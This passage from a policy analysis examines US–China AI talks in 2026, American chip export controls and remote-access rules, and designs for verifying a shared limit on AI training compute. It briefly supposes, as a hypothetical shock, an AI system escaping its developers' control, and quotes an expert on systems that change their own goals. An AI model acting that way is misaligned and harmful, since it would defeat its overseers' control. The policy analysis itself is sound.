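Suppose, with invented numbers, that better relations alone gave some kind of AI talks in 2026 a 60% chance, and that the two shocks raised it to 80%. The likelihood ratio is then 80 / 60, or about 1.3, so the talks are barely evidence that the shocks mattered. An incident channel might have had a 10% chance without the shocks and 40% with them, a ratio of 4, which makes it better evidence. A sceptic could reply that a hotline is the obvious thing for two rivals to agree on, as in 1963, and put the chance without the shocks at 25%, which would lower the ratio to 1.6.

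Trade diplomacy is the alternative explanation for the talks. The United States and China began AI talks during two thaws in their economic relations, in 2023 and 2026. DeepSeek's model appeared in January 2025, when a new US administration was about to raise tariffs on China, and no talks followed. These few cases don't show whether talks depended on the state of the relationship or the kind of shock, because DeepSeek also gave Americans a reason to compete and little reason to talk.

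The 2026 AI talks went through the trade negotiators. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, chaired the September session, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting. Trade also gave both sides a reason to keep meeting. They were working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods in each direction and had extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that Trump wanted farm sales after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Using the trade negotiators got the AI talks started quickly, but it could also allow the next tariff dispute to disrupt them.

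Meanwhile, the two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports a regular meeting that month on avoiding accidents at sea. An AI incident channel is similar to these arrangements, so officials were extending a kind of cooperation they already knew, as the gradual model would predict.

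Confidence may also have helped. Chan told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gave him more freedom to approve discussions. In 1946 a similar belief made American officials less willing to accept international control of the bomb. The two cases are compatible because a government that thinks it is ahead can talk at little risk but sees little reason to limit itself.

The shocks probably determined much of what the two governments discussed in 2026 and made the subject more urgent, but they seem less important as a reason the governments were talking at all. The strong version of the shock-driven model has not failed yet, because it allows a year for a binding limit. That year ends in April 2027 for Mythos and July 2027 for the Hugging Face incident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, doubts that much more will come. He thought September's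 results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### What both governments still refuse

Trump's position on regulation depends on who would do the regulating. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate rules for safety reasons (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), in *Trump*). At the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might stifle the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal. Trump's two statements are consistent if he means light rules that each country writes for itself. They rule out an international body that could inspect American companies. He has also made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and Bessent regards that lead as the best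 defence against Chinese models.

Some American politicians want much more. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But that would be a domestic law, and the administration opposes it.

China's government is more willing to talk about global governance. In Geneva it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, and in Shenzhen Xi called for cooperation. But it opposes rules that others make without it. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a declaration on AI that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that no one should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). China also continues to reject American limits on its access to computing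 power, which are the most direct constraint on its AI industry.

Neither government has agreed to slow down. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, published essays urging more caution in AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish technology report, describes how Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong that week. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered more than anything else and that any restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, preferred the model of civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory reporting of incidents. They were not speaking for the Chinese government.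 But the September agreement would also need a duty to report incidents in order to work, and such a duty is far less demanding than a cap on what either country may build.

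## AI compute controls and the prospects for shared limits

American chip controls are the tightest constraint that either the United States or China places on the other's AI industry. The main rule dates from 7 October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most politicians had used a modern AI system. Officials have since changed it many times, mostly because of evasion, lobbying or trade talks. The controls still restrict only one side, so a shared limit would need a different design and China's consent.

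### The rule of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the reasons for the rule. The bureau said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The bureau treated AI as a tool of the Chinese state and didn't raise the possibility that an AI system might cause harm on its own.

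No single event seems to have prompted the rule. In 2015 the United States restricted exports to four Chinese organisations because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear weapons work, and it added others in 2019 and 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) connects the rule to a review that a senior official had announced to Congress in July. In August the government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. The rule's origin thus fits the rivalry view, although officials also built it up in stages, which fits the gradual model.

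The bureau called the control unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export control regime adopted its own, but none has. The obvious candidate, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and needs consensus to change its lists.

The United States instead approached the two allies that make the most important chipmaking equipment. By the summer of 2022, American officials were pressing the Netherlands to restrict more of ASML's machines. Japan introduced controls on 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch government began requiring licences for more lithography machines that September. Neither government named China as the target. These controls and the American rule amount to a small supplier regime for equipment, which the three countries reached by bargaining.

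Denial also has the advantage over a shared limit that a government can impose it without warning. When companies complained that they had been given no time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Negotiations over a shared limit would give both sides time to stockpile.

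### Revisions and reversals

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell to China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance relative to the chip's size. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that officials presented the changes as closing loopholes.

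By then ChatGPT had been available for almost a year. The 2023 text says more than the original about advanced AI models and how they might help design weapons, which may reflect ChatGPT's influence. But the rule changes dealt with redesigned chips and resale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.

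In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after the industry and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

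Policy on sales to China itself changed direction even faster. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government required licences for it. In July the government said it would grant them, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and during trade talks about Chinese rare-earth minerals. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

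| Date | Change | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Long-standing military concerns |
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch equipment controls | American pressure on allies |
| October 2023 | Broader chip limits, more countries | Redesigned chips and resale |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and more equipment | Gaps in the earlier rules |
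| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule | Resale, and competition over where companies build data centres |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Partly DeepSeek's success |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Lobbying and allied complaints |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Lobbying and trade talks |
| December 2025 | H200 sales announced | Lobbying during a trade truce |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad | Rentals by Chinese companies, with a scandal affecting the timing |

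A demonstration plausibly contributed to only one of these ten changes. DeepSeek's R1 model strengthened calls in Congress to restrict the H20, but the restriction lasted three months. Opponents cited the same model as evidence that the controls didn't work.

### Renting chips abroad

For several years Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give the bureau power over remote access.

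The bureau changed its position in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that share work. The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this older requirement applies when such a company buys the capacity or is its main remote user. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable.

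TPP multiplies trillions of operations a second by bits per operation, so the limit converts into H100s as follows:

1. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.
2. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives the same answer, because the chip does twice as many of them.
3. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's figure of 750 H100s, taken from TechCrunch, comes from rounding the chip's score to 16,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

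At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. A Chinese company could therefore complete a training run of that size in about five months without exceeding the limit. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete at the largest scale, but they can still train models that would have been among the world's best in early 2025.

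A few days before the rule, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* shows that the rule was already in preparation by late August, so the scandal probably affected its date more than its contents. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* says the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

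The AI incidents of 2026 had little visible influence on the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, sees the rule as a sign of growing concern about hacking and biological weapons, but the passages he quotes are about stopping companies from certain countries from training advanced models. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the purpose is to prevent circumvention.

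The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, which could make it easier to trade the controls for a limit on AI or for something else.

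### Thresholds for training runs

Laws that set thresholds for training compute have a different history from the chip rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law contained no such threshold. After ChatGPT, legislators added a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

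The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

Belfield explains that governments chose compute as the measure because developers know roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training a model. Compute is a crude measure, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it.

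ChatGPT thus helped produce rules that each government applied to companies in its own market, whereas the earlier chip controls applied to a rival. Neither kind of rule limits the size of model an American company may train. The EU law requires precautions above its threshold, and the American order mainly required reports. A shared limit would have to ban training above a set threshold and use control over chips to make the ban hard to evade.

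### Three designs for a shared limit

Plans for such a limit already exist. Belfield proposed one in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted another in 2025. A proposal from October 2026 relies on chips that can run AI models but can't train them.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Chips that run but don't train |
|---|---|---|---|
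| **What inspectors would count** | Operations in each training run, and any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Advanced chips, from the factory to each owner | Chips that can still train models |
| **Who would inspect** | A technical body under a US–China council, alongside both countries' intelligence agencies | National regulators, then an International AI Agency | Most naturally, inspectors at chip factories and the remaining training sites |
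| **What exists now** | Satellites, sales records, visits to known sites | Export licences, company reports, government testing institutes | Chips designed mainly for inference |
| **What remains unbuilt** | The council and inspectorate, a full list of existing chips, secure ways to tell training from inference | The agency, a worldwide chip registry, secure features on chips | A general-purpose chip that a determined state can't adapt for training |

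#### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which EU law starts to require precautions. It would forbid anyone to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, although people could keep using existing models.

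The limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would slow down a cheat who stayed just under it. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and almost five years for one of 10<sup>24</sup>.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years, and the same 16 chips could finish in little more than two months. To keep the original protection, the treaty's limit would have to fall below one chip. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some AI research and has governments check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers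 and intelligence gathering.

The research ban looks like the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it in a small run that the treaty allows. MIRI's team thinks there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. That makes monitoring conceivable, but each government would be questioning people who know its most valuable technical secrets.

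MIRI's team acknowledges that the plan would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information and had no political support in 2025. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This staged approach is closer to past agreements, in which rivals accepted communication and notification long before intrusive inspection.

#### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

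Belfield's proposal starts with national regulation. Companies would first tell their government about very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and later might need permission. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how data centres use their chips. International certification would build on these national rules and would be required for importing advanced chips.

His first step towards controlling the chips themselves is to give each one a unique identity and record it in a registry. Later steps are records of every change of owner, random audits and security features on the chip. He expects all this to take years or decades.

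The November 2026 rule creates a small part of such a registry. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered recipients if exporters file monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports must list the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP), destination and ultimate owners. Data centres elsewhere must also find out who controls their customers to keep buying American chips. Officials could later use these records for another purpose, as the gradual model would predict. But the reports don't cover chips inside the United States, where much of the world's AI compute is.

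Belfield's plan also uses access to chips as its main incentive. This may work well for countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which want American chips and have few alternatives. It works less well for China, because the United States would have to offer to sell chips that it has withheld from China for four years. If the offer excluded China, the agreement would be a supplier regime with a certification scheme.

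#### Chips that run but don't train

A chip that could run AI models but not train them would reduce the need to monitor how its owner uses it. Inspectors could check the design at the factory and concentrate on the much smaller number of chips that can train models. Countries without AI developers of their own might accept this readily, since they mostly want to use AI.

During a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates, while a small group can answer a user's question by itself. A chip designer could exploit this difference. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a "fixed set" design, in which each chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small group of partners chosen in advance. The chips would be useful for inference but poorly suited to a large training run.

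The 2022 chip controls were an accidental test of a modest limit on connection speed, because they allowed sales of fast chips with slower connections. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made up for much of the lost speed. A stricter limit might have worked, but the case shows that engineers can adapt to a modest one.

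A manufacturer could instead build one model's weights into a chip's circuits. Such a chip couldn't train anything, but it would lose much of its value when a better model appeared. Buyers would have little reason to choose it unless governments restricted the alternatives.

Modern training also uses a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and its developer trains it on the successful attempts. Inference chips could produce the attempts, while far fewer training chips updated the weights. Inference chips could also run thousands of copies of a model skilled at breaking into computer networks. The design would therefore do more to slow the creation of more capable models than to prevent the misuse of existing ones.

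### Which inspection tools are ready

Governments could start tracking new chips soon, because so few companies make them. A registry mainly needs serial numbers, sales records and occasional visits. A trusted server can also provide some evidence of a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional location software by late 2025. Location checks would help to detect chips smuggled to another country, but they can't show what a chip is doing.

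Methods for checking how a chip is used are much less advanced. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might answer late, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work. MIRI's team considers such remote methods immature and adds that owners could defeat them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for instance by refusing to update the chips' software. Its plan therefore begins with on-site inspections.

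The country that owns the chips also has to accept these tools. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip could be secretly tracked or disabled. Nvidia denied this. The regulator may partly have wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but it would have a much stronger case against a chip that sent data to an American server. A shared system would probably need hardware that engineers from both countries could examine and that neither country could secretly control.

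### The inspection trade-off in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control was that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the country being inspected. Inside a declared data centre, sampling could make this fairly easy. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and that each chip keeps a reliable record of its work. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is:

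*q* = 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

Inspectors would need to check 92 chips for a 60% chance of detecting cheating and 299 for a 95% chance. In a centre with 100,000 chips, they could deter cheating by checking about 0.3% of the records. They wouldn't need to see customers' data or the model itself if the records contained only the amount and type of computing.

The calculation assumes that the owner can't falsify the records, but nobody has yet shown that a chip can keep them secure from a government that has physical possession of it and years to tamper with it. Engineers would also have to examine the chip closely enough to trust it, which might teach them how to attack it.

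The trade-off is worse outside declared sites, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the government will use a hidden site. This agreement would fail in the earlier example, where a state complied only if the chance of detection was at least 60%, and more sampling at declared sites wouldn't help.

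Raising the 30% would require searching factories, military bases or other buildings with suspicious power use, where inspectors are most likely to learn something useful for an attack. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the weakest part of enforcement. That weakness is more worrying because fixing it would conflict with the security requirement.

Each country would also have its own reasons to refuse. The United States would want to exempt sites where cloud companies do military and intelligence work, but China would then suspect that forbidden training was happening there. A full count in China would reveal smuggled chips and might expose their suppliers. Beijing would be unlikely to declare those chips without an amnesty, which Congress would probably dislike.

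A very high compute limit would be easier to check than a low one. A forbidden run that needed 100,000 chips would require a site large enough for satellites to find, while the 16 chips in MIRI's limit could fit in a cupboard. Governments that wanted an agreement quickly could start with the largest training runs and accept that it would do little about smaller ones. Algorithmic progress would then weaken the agreement unless they kept lowering the limit and accepted more inspection each time.

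### Does denial build leverage or destroy trust?

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls give the United States something to trade. China wants better chips, and Belfield's scheme depends on countries accepting oversight to get them. Controls also reduce the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that verification becomes harder as hardware spreads. If China is well behind, it may also have more reason to accept a limit that holds back the leader.

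Critics can reply that, as the security dilemma suggests, Chinese leaders learn from the controls to expect American hostility whatever they do, so they may distrust even an offer of a shared limit. If the controls also spur China to build a successful chip industry, American chips would lose their value as an incentive. Monitoring is possible because there are few chip manufacturers, so adding more would also make eventual inspections harder.

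The two arguments concern different quantities, so both can be right. Take the earlier example in which restraint is worth 3 to a government if both sides practise it, and keeping a free hand while the other holds back is worth 4. Suppose the United States offers China access to chips worth *A* in return for restraint, and China believes the promise with probability *t*. China prefers restraint when:

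3 + *tA* ≥ 4

| Value of chip access (*A*) | Trust needed (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | No deal at any level of trust |

Controls raise *A*, because access is worth little to a country that can already buy the chips. They may also lower *t*. Progress in Chinese chipmaking reduces *A* over time, so an offer of access gets weaker the longer Washington waits to make it. Even a generous offer is useless if Chinese officials expect the next administration to withdraw it.

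The H20 and H200 episodes are bad for *t*. Within nine months, the United States banned a chip, allowed it, took a share of the revenue and then approved a much better one. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that access depends on lobbying and trade relations rather than on restraint in AI. They could also conclude that the United States would eventually sell the chips without getting any restraint in return.

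The best evidence that controls create leverage comes from trade. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and in return China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals. No American government appears to have offered China chips in return for a limit on training, so the leverage argument remains untested in the most important case, negotiating limits on AI.

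The evidence that controls destroy trust is also limited. The Geneva talks, the incident channel and the Shenzhen summit all came while the controls were in place, so the controls evidently don't prevent talks or modest agreements. They may still prevent more demanding agreements, since letting a rival's inspectors into data centres requires far more trust than an incident channel does.

A shock could lower or raise the trust that an offer of chip access requires. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and convinced both governments that a free hand was worth only 3.5, chip access worth 2 would require 25% trust instead of 50%. If an AI attack instead raised the value of a free hand to 5, the same offer would require 100% trust. A shock that lowered the required trust would help more if it came soon, because China's own chips are improving.

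Even after a demonstration that favoured shared limits, unilateral controls would be quicker to adopt. The United States could respond to a frightening event by lowering the 12 million TPP limit in another interim rule, which can take effect on the day of publication. A shared limit would need a declared list of chips, inspectors whom both sides accepted and a believable promise of access. Officials could prepare for a shared limit before any shock by trying out inspections at a few commercial data centres in each country and writing down which controls Washington would lift in return.
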